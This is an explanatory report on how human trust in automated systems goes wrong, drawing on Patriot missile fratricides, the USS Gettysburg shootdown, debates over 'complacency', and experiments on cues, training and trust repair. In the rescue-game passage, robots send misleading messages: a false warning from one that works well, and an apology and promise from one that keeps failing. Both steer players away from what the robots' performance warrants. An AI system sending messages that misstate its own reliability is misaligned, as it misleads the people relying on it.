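Both figures are correct. The first measures the risk to a pilot of flying near Patriot. The crew needs to know how likely it is that an object labelled "missile" really is one, and the second figure is much closer to that. Friendly flights outnumbered the engaged missiles by more than 4,500 to one, so even if aircraft were very rarely mistaken for missiles, those mistakes could account for a large share of the engagements.

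The right amount of trust in the label therefore depends on how many real missiles there are. Suppose Patriot engages every real missile and wrongly engages one friendly flight in 20,500, whatever else is happening. Over 41,000 flights, the results would be:

| Real missiles | Wrongful engagements | Share of engagements that are fratricides |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 90 | 2 | 2% |
| 9 | 2 | 18% |
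| 0 | 2 | 100% |

A crew under attack from 900 missiles could accept nearly every missile label, but the same crew with the same equipment should doubt every one if the enemy has no missiles left. The Defense Science Board similarly said that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

A more accurate system would help, but to keep fratricides to 1 per cent of engagements with only nine real missiles, Patriot could wrongly engage no more than one in about 450,000 friendly flights. That error rate would be 22 times lower than the one in 2003.

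The two kinds of missile label also deserved different amounts of trust. US crews engaged ten objects as ballistic missiles. Nine were real, and the other was the false track that led to White's death. The only object they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. This difference does not show in the overall figure of 82 per cent correct. A single case cannot establish how often the anti-radiation label was wrong, but the British inquiry gives good reason to doubt the label, because its criteria were much broader than the threat from Iraq.

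These calculations are rough. With only 11 engagements, the underlying share of fratricides could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The rate of one in 20,500 is imprecise because not every sortie passed within range of a Patriot battery, and some passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, which would make the error rate per observation much lower. It would not change the 18 per cent, which is a share of engagements.

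The share of wrongful engagements also differs somewhat from the share of wrong labels, because crews did not fire at everything the computer called a missile. The AI Incident Database account quotes a reporter who had travelled with a Patriot unit and said operators sometimes saw incoming missiles that did not exist. If crews held their fire against many of these, the share of wrong labels was higher than the share of wrongful engagements. But crews also left some real missiles alone. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Central Command said that crews did not engage six Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were likely to land.

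A crew that knew all these figures should still have fired at most of the supposed ballistic missiles. If US units had refused all ten of those engagements, they would have spared one aircraft and let nine missiles through to the areas they were defending. A label that is wrong one time in ten can be good enough to act on when ignoring it is so dangerous, but that error rate also justifies a quick check if there is time. If the crew that fired on the Tornado had waited, the label would probably have corrected itself, although waiting would have endangered them if the missile had been real.

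### Withdrawing Patriot's authority to fire

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, responded to the second shootdown by barring them from engaging any target without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this effectively "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon to get permission first. US units launched no more Patriot missiles in the campaign, but they also faced no more ballistic missiles that they needed to stop.

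Whether the Air Force trusted Patriot too little when it restricted the system depends on what it expected Iraq to launch. The restriction looks like a move from overtrust to undertrust, because Patriot had just stopped nine missiles and a tenth might have got through while its crew waited for permission. But if the Air Force expected few further missiles, the restriction may have been reasonable, since nearly every new "missile" would then have been a false track or a friendly aircraft.

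The restriction also applied to every kind of target, so in Lee and See's terms it had low functional specificity. It prevented automatic fire at friendly aircraft, as intended, but slowed the response to ballistic missiles just as much. The policy turned out not to harm the Air Force.

Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. They could do much more harm in a large missile attack, when he supports highly automated operation because people who insist on controlling each step could not keep up. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, write that operators have to find a middle ground between "blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust". This is difficult because the number of real missiles changes, and a level of trust that suits a quiet month could be disastrous when a war starts.

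We can learn more about the harm distrust might cause from Patriot's withdrawal than from the armed ground robots that soldiers left unused in Iraq, because Patriot already had a record of successful engagements.

### What the Army changed

The F/A-18 case showed that putting launchers on standby was a poor way to prevent automatic fire. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which keeps the system from firing until an operator explicitly agrees to the engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This moves Patriot from level six back to level five on the ten-level scale of automation, and an order to prepare the launchers no longer accidentally causes the system to fire.

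Requiring an operator's approval adds protection only if the operator can judge whether the computer is right. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, because the crew will accept whatever it recommends. The Defense Science Board also wanted crews to have more control, and recommended training them on confusing scenarios that included surprises.

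In 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software meant to fix many of the problems found in Iraq. The test also included a new coordination centre at battalion headquarters, meant to give more people a fuller picture of the airspace so that the decision to fire would no longer rest with two people in a van. Hawley's team found that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard of performance. According to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly ignored these problems.

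His team then worked with the Air Defense School on a different kind of training, in which expert instructors gave operators deliberate practice with difficult cases. A demonstration with an operational unit had positive results. Air defense units could then acquire more training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the new method. After a later test, the Pentagon's head of operational testing reported that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

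By 2017, Hawley saw some progress. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and had added more oversight of decisions to fire. Training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught trainees how to question the computer's classification. But the courses were not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. When tests departed from the script, errors similar to those in Iraq still occurred.

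Hawley gives no comparable counts of those errors before and after the reforms, so we cannot tell how much safer Patriot became. His account does suggest that the Army found it easier to admit that the system made mistakes than to give crews enough practice to recognise them. That practice matters because general doubt about Patriot would not help an operator tell a real missile from a false one.

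Some British recommendations aimed to prevent the confusion before it reached a Patriot crew, without requiring anyone to trust Patriot more or less. The Royal Air Force's reviewing commander wanted every aircraft to check its IFF with a control authority after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every way the IFF could fail. If the Tornado's crew had known that their IFF had failed, they could have followed the procedure for that failure.

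### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Friendly fire alone is not evidence of misplaced trust in a machine. Reports attributed the loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026 to a pilot's misidentification. That incident would count as overtrust only if an investigation found that the pilot had relied on a faulty automated system.

The evidence is stronger for USS *Gettysburg*, a US Navy cruiser that fired on two friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets early on 22 December 2024. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group that had already tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times. The first shot destroyed one jet after both people aboard had ejected. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the second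 shot missed the other jet by one or two plane lengths.

The Navy's heavily redacted investigation, released in December 2025, describes problems with both systems that should have helped the crew recognise the jets. Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had had regular outages for weeks and stopped working for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF equipment had several intermittent faults, including displays that showed old information. TWZ reports that the watch team on duty did not know the IFF was failing.

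A shift change contributed to this ignorance. New operators took over while the jets were returning, and nobody had told them about the fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). They also had less radar information than usual, because the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land and a radar aircraft overhead had equipment trouble. People aboard the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the jets appeared on their displays as "unknown" instead of "friendly", Air Force Times reports.

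An IFF fault that operators do not know about can make a friendly aircraft look like an enemy. Suppose 99 out of 100 friendly aircraft answer a working IFF system, while missiles never do. If a crew initially thought an object was nine times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile, and it does not answer, they should now think it is about 11 times as likely to be a missile as a friendly aircraft. But if the ship's equipment is broken and cannot receive any answers, the display looks the same even though the silence provides no information, and the object is still nine times as likely to be friendly.

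The Patriot crew in the Tornado case had a similar problem, although the fault there was in the aircraft. In both cases, people could interpret silence correctly only if they knew whether the identification system was working. The *Gettysburg*'s operators needed high temporal specificity, meaning trust that changes with the machine's condition from moment to moment, but they could not adjust their trust to a fault they had not heard about.

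Some people in the strike group received evidence that the missile label was wrong. At about the time of the first launch, the group's legal adviser saw friendly markings on an object that others had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, an officer responsible for monitoring the situation, gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes. According to TWZ, the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

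That delay explains little about the loss of the first jet, because the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. It mattered more for aircraft the crew might have attacked next, including a third Super Hornet they had targeted but not fired on. The delay is also weak evidence of overtrust, because people cannot choose a machine's output over a warning they did not hear.

Official and press accounts of the investigation differ in how much they attribute to trust. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators cited overreliance on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology. Air Force Times quotes the phrase "expectation and false belief" in describing the crew's assumption that Link 16 and the IFF were working. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*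 (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a crew that did not challenge its captain's decision forcefully enough. It does not mention trust or the faulty equipment.

The evidence supports both overtrust and lost information as explanations. The watch team overtrusted the IFF because nobody had told them about the fault, so their trust may have been reasonable given what they knew. The crew as a whole is harder to excuse, because several watchstanders told investigators that the IFF often had problems. Collectively, the crew had seen enough failures to trust it less, but that knowledge did not reach the people who needed it that night.

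Although the captain lacked some information, investigators concluded that his decision to fire was wrong given what he did have, and that he and others could have understood and reduced the risk from the faults. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. Some of his crew's mistakes, such as believing that every jet had landed, had more to do with people than machines. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the strike group, and its crew had not helped plan that day's mission.

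The decision to fire was also made differently than in the Patriot cases. Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew accepted the classification. The *Gettysburg*'s captain chose to fire after his team had assembled an incomplete picture from several systems. Public accounts do not establish whether software or a person first identified the jets as missiles, so it would be premature to call this automation bias.

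A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system and started 15 training initiatives. If other crews used the same faulty equipment without firing at friendly jets, the fault alone cannot explain the shootdown. A fair test of the role of trust would compare what those crews and the *Gettysburg*'s crew knew and expected.

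## How much of the harm is due to trust?

Investigators blamed overreliance for the two BlueCruise crashes and named complacency or misplaced faith in technology in several other cases. Many researchers think such findings explain little. Some object that these terms only restate the failure. Others look for the cause in the machine's design, or in decisions an organisation made years before anyone used it.

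### Does "complacency" explain anything?

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that explaining behaviour as complacency substitutes one label for another without breaking the behaviour down into things researchers can measure. They also argue that no evidence could prove the explanation wrong, and that people apply it to situations far from the ones it came from.

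The Tempe crash shows why the first two charges are persuasive. The safety driver did not watch the road, and investigators spoke of "automation complacency". If the only evidence of complacency is that she did not watch, the word adds nothing. If she had watched and still missed the pedestrian, someone could have said that complacency made her watch carelessly. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study what people do than guess at their state of mind. Their objection applies equally to trust when researchers infer it from the reliance they want to explain.

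Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue that an operator with several jobs cannot look at everything, so even one who monitors perfectly will miss some failures. A miss proves complacency only if the operator looked less often than was optimal. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as saying that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

Parasuraman's flight simulator can illustrate this. Participants had 10 seconds to notice each malfunction that the automation missed, so anyone who wanted to catch them all had to look at the gauges about 60 times in a ten-minute block. The better automation missed 2 malfunctions per block and the worse one missed 7. Suppose that each look loses a participant 1 point on the joystick task and each malfunction caught earns 10. With the better automation, someone who looks 60 times loses 60 points and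 gains 20, so she would do better to ignore the gauges. With the worse automation, she loses the same 60 points but gains 70, so looking is worthwhile.

The experimenters did not specify how bad it was to miss a malfunction, so we cannot determine how often participants should have checked for one. The experiments therefore cannot show whether participants with steady or variable automation were closer to the optimal rate.

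### The case for measuring it

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008. They argue that trust is distinct from performance, that researchers can measure it through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and that claims about it can be shown to be false. A 2025 replication gives some support to the last point. It found no effect of trust on how quickly people resumed manual control, so a claim about trust can fail a test.

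Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency appears in both experts and novices when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) came close to meeting Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard. They gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process, worked out what information a person would need to verify each diagnosis, and recorded how much of it participants looked at. Participants checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

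In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker called Parasuraman and Manzey's model circular because it links complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on. Such an explanation is circular if the same missed failure is the only evidence for all three, but not if each is measured separately. The Ford in San Antonio recorded its driver's glances before the crash, so there is separate evidence that he was not watching, but no such record shows that he was not watching because he trusted the car.

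The defenders therefore argue more convincingly than their critics about whether complacency and automation bias exist. Their case that trust causes them is weaker, because their own review ties complacency to competing tasks.

### Blame and the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about who takes the blame. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

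One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they switched off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers reported human error, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Plant managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

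An investigator could call this undertrust, because the operators overruled a safety system that was right, or overtrust, because they believed a misleading instrument. The operators made both mistakes because a gauge was missing.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. Her concept describes how blame shifts, but it does not show how much control a particular person had. The San Antonio driver, for example, had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear view. Blaming a person also does not always clear the designers of responsibility. The NTSB listed the drivers' overreliance first in its findings on BlueCruise, then addressed its recommendations to Ford and the government.

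### Decisions made years earlier

*Machine Failing* (Ding, Texas National Security Review, 2024) traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements first, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its future operators can comment only near the end. By then it costs too much to change the design, so operators are left with confusing displays and known faults.

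In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so controllers had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for displaying the rate of change.

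Aegis may also have misled the crew by reassigning track numbers. According to one reconstruction, it gave the airliner a new number without alerting anyone and reused the old one for a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land. Crew members who asked about the old number would have received correct data about the wrong aircraft. Neither explanation involves too much trust in a faulty machine. The 153-page official investigation report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

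The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with a tanker, which killed ten sailors, is less at odds with the trust account. The captain had got used to running the navigation system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions. Backup mode removed built-in safeguards and let crew at several stations take over the steering. If he avoided the automation because he doubted it, the design did its damage through its effect on his trust. The same goes for Patriot, whose known faults were not taught in the training course. Parasuraman and Riley's concept of automation "abuse" by designers already allows for design causing harm in this way.

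Ding's evidence is limited. Three of the four cases are accidents, chosen because other theories have already been used to explain them. Most military software of the period was developed with the waterfall method, so a list of accidents would mostly contain waterfall systems even if the method were harmless. The fourth case is a success, an Air Force planning tool that its developers repaired with users' help within 12 hours during the 2021 Kabul airlift. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission. The Patriot case draws heavily on Hawley, so it does not independently confirm his account.

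### Why the shares do not add up

The harm from accidents can rarely be divided into separate shares, such as 30 per cent due to trust and 70 per cent due to design, because accidents need several things to go wrong together. In the earlier injury calculation, overtrust raised expected injuries from 0.2 to 0.4 per 1,000 tasks, so correcting the supervisor's trust would prevent half of the injuries. A machine that never failed dangerously or a perfect barrier would prevent all of them. Trust then accounts for half the harm and design for all of it. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some injuries could be prevented in either way.

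A share for trust alone also depends on how common overtrust is among people who came to no harm. In the earlier example of 40 crashes, 30 of them by overtrusting drivers, overtrust accounts for none of the crashes if those drivers cover 75 per cent of the miles. If they cover 25 per cent, they would have had only about 3 crashes at the other drivers' rate, so overtrust accounts for about 27 of the 40, or two-thirds. (Even this assumes that the overtrusting drivers were no drunker or more tired than the rest.)

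### Four questions for a single case

For one accident, it is possible to ask something narrower:

1. Was the machine less reliable in that situation than the person believed?
2. Did the belief shape what the person did?
3. Did the person have the time, information and authority to act otherwise?
4. Would acting otherwise have changed the outcome?

Overtrust explains the harm only if the answer to all four questions is yes. For undertrust, the first question becomes whether the machine was *more* reliable than the person believed. The first two questions address Dekker and Hollnagel's objection, since they require separate evidence of a belief, not just the failure itself. The third addresses Elish's objection.

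In the table, "documented" means a record, test or witness directly supports the answer. "Inferred" means someone reasoned to the answer from other evidence, and "unknown" means the evidence favours neither answer.

| Case | 1. Reliability misjudged? | 2. Belief shaped action? | 3. Able to act otherwise? | 4. Outcome would change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, BlueCruise | Yes, inferred | Yes, inferred | Yes, documented | Yes, inferred |
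| Philadelphia, BlueCruise | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, inferred | Yes, inferred |
| Tempe, Uber test car | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, inferred | Yes, inferred |
| Texas, Tesla Model 3 | Unknown | No, inferred | Unknown | Yes, inferred |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Yes, inferred | Yes, inferred | Lacked information, documented | Yes, inferred |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, inferred |
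| USS *Gettysburg* | Yes, documented | Yes, inferred | Captain yes, inferred; watch team lacked information, documented | Yes, inferred |
| Guam, silenced warnings (undertrust) | Yes, inferred | Yes, documented | Yes, inferred | Yes, inferred |

The San Antonio crash is the best candidate for overtrust among the road crashes. The third answer holds even if one accepts the driver's account. KSAT's *NTSB says overreliance of a semi autonomous vehicle caused 2024 deadly* (2026) reports that he told police the stopped Honda had no lights on, but a driver ahead of him saw it and changed lanes. The first two answers are weaker because nobody established what the driver who crashed expected his car to do.

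For Philadelphia, the NTSB would answer yes to the second question, but "unknown" seems fairer because alcohol alone could have produced the same behaviour.

Accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown conflict on whether an operator approved the firing, which determines whether misplaced trust is a plausible cause. In Hawley's account, the batteries fired automatically, which makes it a case of mode confusion. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses in which the operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". If the report is right, it is reasonable to suspect automation bias.

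On the *Gettysburg*, the third answer differs between the captain and the watch team. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker's 2015 article, argues that systems lose situation awareness and people do not. That goes too far for the captain, whose decision investigators judged wrong given the information he had. It fits the watch team well, because the problem there was less any individual's trust than a handover that left out the fault in the identification equipment.

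The silenced warning system at Guam comes closest to showing harm caused by miscalibrated trust. The error was undertrust by an organisation, the Federal Aviation Administration, which silenced the system because of its false alarms. That reason is on record, and the agency did not have to decide in seconds.

Readers should be suspicious that every entry in the last column is yes, because holding fire is obviously right once we know that an aircraft was friendly. The fairer comparison is with a rule that the crew could have followed without knowing that, and always holding fire would have let real missiles through.

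### When the answer to the third question is no

Better calibration helps only someone who can act on it. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) gives an extreme example, the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software could push the aircraft's nose down. Before the first of its two fatal crashes, Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed. They could not have trusted it too much or too little, so training in appropriate trust would not have helped them. They needed to know about the software and to have practised counteracting it.

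The Tornado case is less clear-cut. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have done much better with so little time and information. A crew that knew how broad the computer's criteria were might have waited, at some risk to itself, but the communications equipment and codes would still have been missing even if the crew had trusted the computer less.

The Army's later rule for engaging aircraft would not have applied to the Tornado case that prompted it, because Patriot had labelled the plane an anti-radiation missile. According to Brookings, the Army's manual now requires crews to engage aircraft in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. Crews may choose the mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically use automatic.

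Where the third answer is yes but the first two are unknown, as in Tempe and Philadelphia, teaching people what the machine can do may not help, because they may already know. A remedy that works whatever the person believes is a safer choice. Emergency braking that reliably recognised a stopped car at highway speed would have protected the people in front of both Fords, whether the drivers were overconfident, drunk or reading a map.

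## What reduces the cost of miscalibrated trust?

Designers and managers can reduce the cost of miscalibrated trust by correcting what people expect of a machine, for example with warnings or training, or by adding protections, such as automatic brakes, that limit the harm even when people expect too much. Researchers have tested corrections mostly in games and simulators, but there is data from ordinary roads on some protections.

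### Warnings based on a person's choices

In *adaptive trust calibration*, software infers overtrust or undertrust from a person's choices and issues a cue only when it finds a problem. Okamura and Yamada tested a version for overtrust in their game about drones and potholes. It works in four steps:

1. The software records whether the person gives a task to the drone or does it herself.
2. It estimates which of them would do better in the current conditions.
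3. If she gave the drone a task that she would do better, it marks the choice as a sign of overtrust.
4. If her latest choice and at least one of the two before it have that mark, it issues a cue.

To detect undertrust, the software would look for tasks she kept even though the drone would do them better. Requiring two marks keeps it from reacting to a single odd choice.

Okamura and Yamada compared four cues with no cue at all. The written message was "This choice might not be a good idea."

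| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct answers, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

All four groups that received cues inspected more by hand once the storm began, but only the group with the written message did so significantly more than the group without cues. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the word "choice" helped because it pointed people to what they could change. The message also became less necessary, appearing for 45 per cent of that group at the tenth checkpoint and 7 per cent at the fifteenth.

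The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the group with the message probably benefited. In the storm, people were right about 86 per cent of the time when they inspected by hand, and the drone was right half the time. Inspecting 63 per cent of checkpoints by hand should therefore give about 73 per cent correct answers, close to the 72 per cent the group achieved. Each person's storm score came from only six checkpoints, so chance had a large effect on it. The group with the message did significantly better than the group without cues on a more sensitive measure, how well people and drone together told damaged road from sound road.

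The message may have worked as an instruction, without changing what anyone believed about the drone. That would still be useful as long as the instruction was right. It was right in this experiment because the experimenters controlled the weather and the drone's reliability. In the field, the software would have to estimate how well the person and the machine were each performing, and a wrong estimate would steer people away from good choices.

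Cues also take attention. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that constant information about a machine can add to workload, and describes a newer method called the Predictive Reliance Calibrator. The calibrator predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a cue, so that the software can omit the cue when it would make little difference.

### Cues that move trust the wrong way

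A cue can lead people to make worse choices. Perkins and colleagues tested cues in their online rescue game with two kinds of robot, one that gained points in all ten rounds and one that lost points in all ten. After the third round, the robots began sending messages. The successful robot warned, "I am not going to be able to accurately identify targets next round." The failing robot apologised and promised to do better.

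After the first message, the number of players who accepted the successful robot's map fell from 23 to 13. The number who accepted the failing robot's map rose from 10 to 18. In the next round the successful robot gained 300 points and the failing robot lost 100, so the messages led players to turn down a gain in one game and accept a loss in the other. (Players who rejected a map could later search the same area themselves, which may have recovered some of the points.)

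Perkins and colleagues count both results as successes because trust moved in the direction they intended. But both messages moved trust away from what the robot's performance warranted. The failing robot's apology produced overtrust, and the successful robot's false warning produced undertrust.

Players ignored the messages after two rounds, which was sensible because the messages had been wrong. But in a real mission, people who have learned to ignore a robot's warnings may also ignore a correct one.

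The evidence is thin. The players were paid online workers with only game points at stake, and Perkins and colleagues label the results preliminary. They report no significance tests and do not give the size of each group, so readers can't tell whether 23 players were nearly all of a group or about half of it.

They also propose that a robot should sometimes "respect" a person's low trust and leave it alone, because the person may be angry, distracted or frustrated rather than mistaken about the robot. The experiment did not test this idea. The robot would need to know why the person is behaving that way, which is hard to infer from choices alone.

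### Training teams for failure

Training can change people's expectations before a mission begins. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, trained 30 three-member drone crews, again with a hidden experimenter in the role of the software pilot. Ten crews received each kind of training:

- **Control training** taught the basic jobs through slides and a practice mission.
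- **Coordination training** also encouraged crews to share essential information. In the practice mission, the pilot sent or requested missing information after 20 seconds instead of 60.
- **Calibration training** warned crews that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, so they would need to be persistent. In the practice mission the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher prompted the crew to send the message again.

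Every crew then flew five 40-minute missions, with staged failures of the pilot or the equipment in the last four.

Crews with coordination training overcame more of the pilot's failures and photographed targets more efficiently than control crews did. They also volunteered more information, relative to how much they requested, than either of the other groups. Johnson and colleagues had designed the training with equipment failures in mind, but the trained crews handled those no better. Such failures forced crews to find new routes for information, and in training they had practised only the usual one.

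Calibration training affected trust but did not significantly improve performance. After the last mission, crews with this training agreed more strongly than the others with the statement "I trusted the pilot," but they were no better than control crews at overcoming the pilot's failures. Scores on a longer trust questionnaire did not differ significantly among the three kinds of training.

The most likely reason is that the crews' trust could not change who did the work, because only the pilot could fly the aircraft. In the earlier example, correcting the inspector's trust helped only if it led her to hand over a task or take one back. The crews needed to know how to communicate with a pilot that had misunderstood them, and those with coordination training did this better than those with calibration training, although they trusted the pilot less.

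It is also unclear whether the calibration training improved calibration, because Johnson and colleagues did not compare trust with the pilot's reliability. Trust that stays high through four missions of failures may be accurate, if failures were rare, or it may be too high. With ten crews in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest performance benefit. The efficiency result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis appears to treat more than 900 scores for individual targets as independent, although they came from only 30 crews.

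### Showing a machine's confidence and limits

Warning people that a machine makes mistakes does not tell them when to doubt it. A display can be more specific, for instance by showing each drone's accuracy or the machine's confidence in its current answer.

Reports conflict on whether disclosing a system's accuracy improves performance. In Shaw's experiment with four simulated drones, accuracy figures and feedback improved students' calibration, but Shaw concluded that this "didn't translate to better performance outcomes". However, de Visser and colleagues reproduce a published analysis of what seems to be the same experiment, in which informed students were significantly more accurate overall and outperformed uninformed students when one drone was faulty. Even so, the experiment is a favourable test of disclosure, because the students received exact figures that never changed.

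A constant on-screen indicator did little in the pothole game. Players without cues mostly kept using the drone even though the indicator showed that it had become less reliable. By contrast, in earlier work by McGuirl and Sarter, which Okamura and Yamada cite, continually updated confidence information improved both trust calibration and performance. Okamura and Yamada suspect that their players noticed the indicator but had no time to work out what it meant for the drone's results. The game also never showed players the correct answers, so they could not see how often the drone was now wrong.

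A confidence display is useful only if it distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones. The machine in the earlier example, with 950 ordinary tasks and 50 rare ones, fails 49 times if it does everything. A display that always reads "95 per cent" is accurate but doesn't help the supervisor decide which tasks to take over. If a better display marked 100 tasks as doubtful, including 40 of the rare ones, and she took over all 100, she would prevent 18 failures on the rare tasks and add about 8 on the ordinary ones. The total would fall to about 39, even though most of the warnings were unnecessary.

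### Apologies, explanations and promises

Researchers have also studied how robots can regain trust after a mistake. Esterwood and Robert, in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, reviewed 22 studies of trust repair with robots and found mixed results. Their counts, leaving out studies in which the result depended on something else, such as timing, are:

| Strategy | Repaired trust | Did not repair trust | Damaged trust |
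|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only two of the 22 studies measured performance. The rest may show whether people feel better about a robot, but they provide little evidence about whether an apology saves time or prevents accidents.

A meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants is slightly more encouraging. Trust repair had a small effect overall, and apologies and explanations worked best, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*. This need not contradict the five failures for explanations in the table, because small experiments often miss a weak effect and are then counted as failures, whereas a meta-analysis combines results across studies.

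Timing may explain some of the disagreement, but the evidence on timing is inconsistent too. Esterwood and Robert report that apologies work better soon after the mistake. In 2015, Robinette, Howard and Wagner found the reverse in a simulated evacuation. Apologies and promises failed immediately after the mistake but worked when the robot made them as it next asked people to follow it. Perhaps people need to have the apology in mind when they decide whether to follow the robot.

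Trust is harder to repair after repeated mistakes. In an experiment with 240 people who worked with a robot, none of the four repair strategies fully restored its perceived trustworthiness after three mistakes, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). Esterwood and Robert (2022) found in *Having The Right Attitude* that a person's attitude to robots affected how well repairs worked. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), generally trusting people were more receptive to apologies. Denials caused more discomfort than apologies or offers of compensation.

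The reason for a failure also affects how much trust an explanation repairs. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants encountered a hazard that their human or robot partner had not protected them from. Some partners explained that they had failed to detect the threat, which repaired trust in their ability, goodwill and integrity. Others explained that they had chosen the fastest route despite the risk, which repaired only trust in their ability. Participants had good reason to respond differently, because a better sensor may prevent the next missed threat, but a partner that puts speed ahead of safety will probably do so again.

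Trust repair reduces the cost of miscalibrated trust only if people trust the robot less than it deserves. If the robot is still unreliable, a successful apology creates overtrust, as the failing robot's apology did in the rescue game. The Michigan researchers therefore advise that a robot should master a task before it tries to regain anyone's trust. They also worry that a robot that has improved may never get another chance to show it.

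### Keeping trust good enough for the task

Webb and Hunt argue that repairing trust after mistakes is too narrow a goal, because a task can require more trust even if nothing has gone wrong. In their framework for *trust satisficing*, a team keeps trust good enough for the task by raising it, by dampening it when the robot is poorly suited to what comes next, or by lowering how much trust the task requires.

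Before a mission, team members would answer a short survey about the robots and learn how they make decisions and where they may fail. During the mission, each robot would keep estimates of how much its teammates trust it and how much it should rely on them. If a firefighter delegated less, overrode a robot more often or kept further away from it, the robot's estimate of her trust would fall. The robot might then explain itself, or the team might give her more control through variable autonomy.

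The right response depends on the robot's reliability as well as on trust. Suppose a crew will skip its own search of a room only if it expects the robot's report to be right 95 per cent of the time:

- If the robot is right 98 per cent of the time and the crew expects 80, an explanation or a demonstration can usefully raise trust.
- If the robot is right 60 per cent of the time in smoke and the crew expects 98, it needs a warning.
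- If the robot is right 60 per cent of the time and the crew knows it, the crew should check the rooms itself or steer the robot. Raising trust would only put people in danger.

A system that detected only that trust was too low for the task would treat the first and third cases alike. Webb and Hunt include dampening to guard against overtrust, but any robot designed to keep people's trust high enough to be useful needs an accurate estimate of its own weaknesses.

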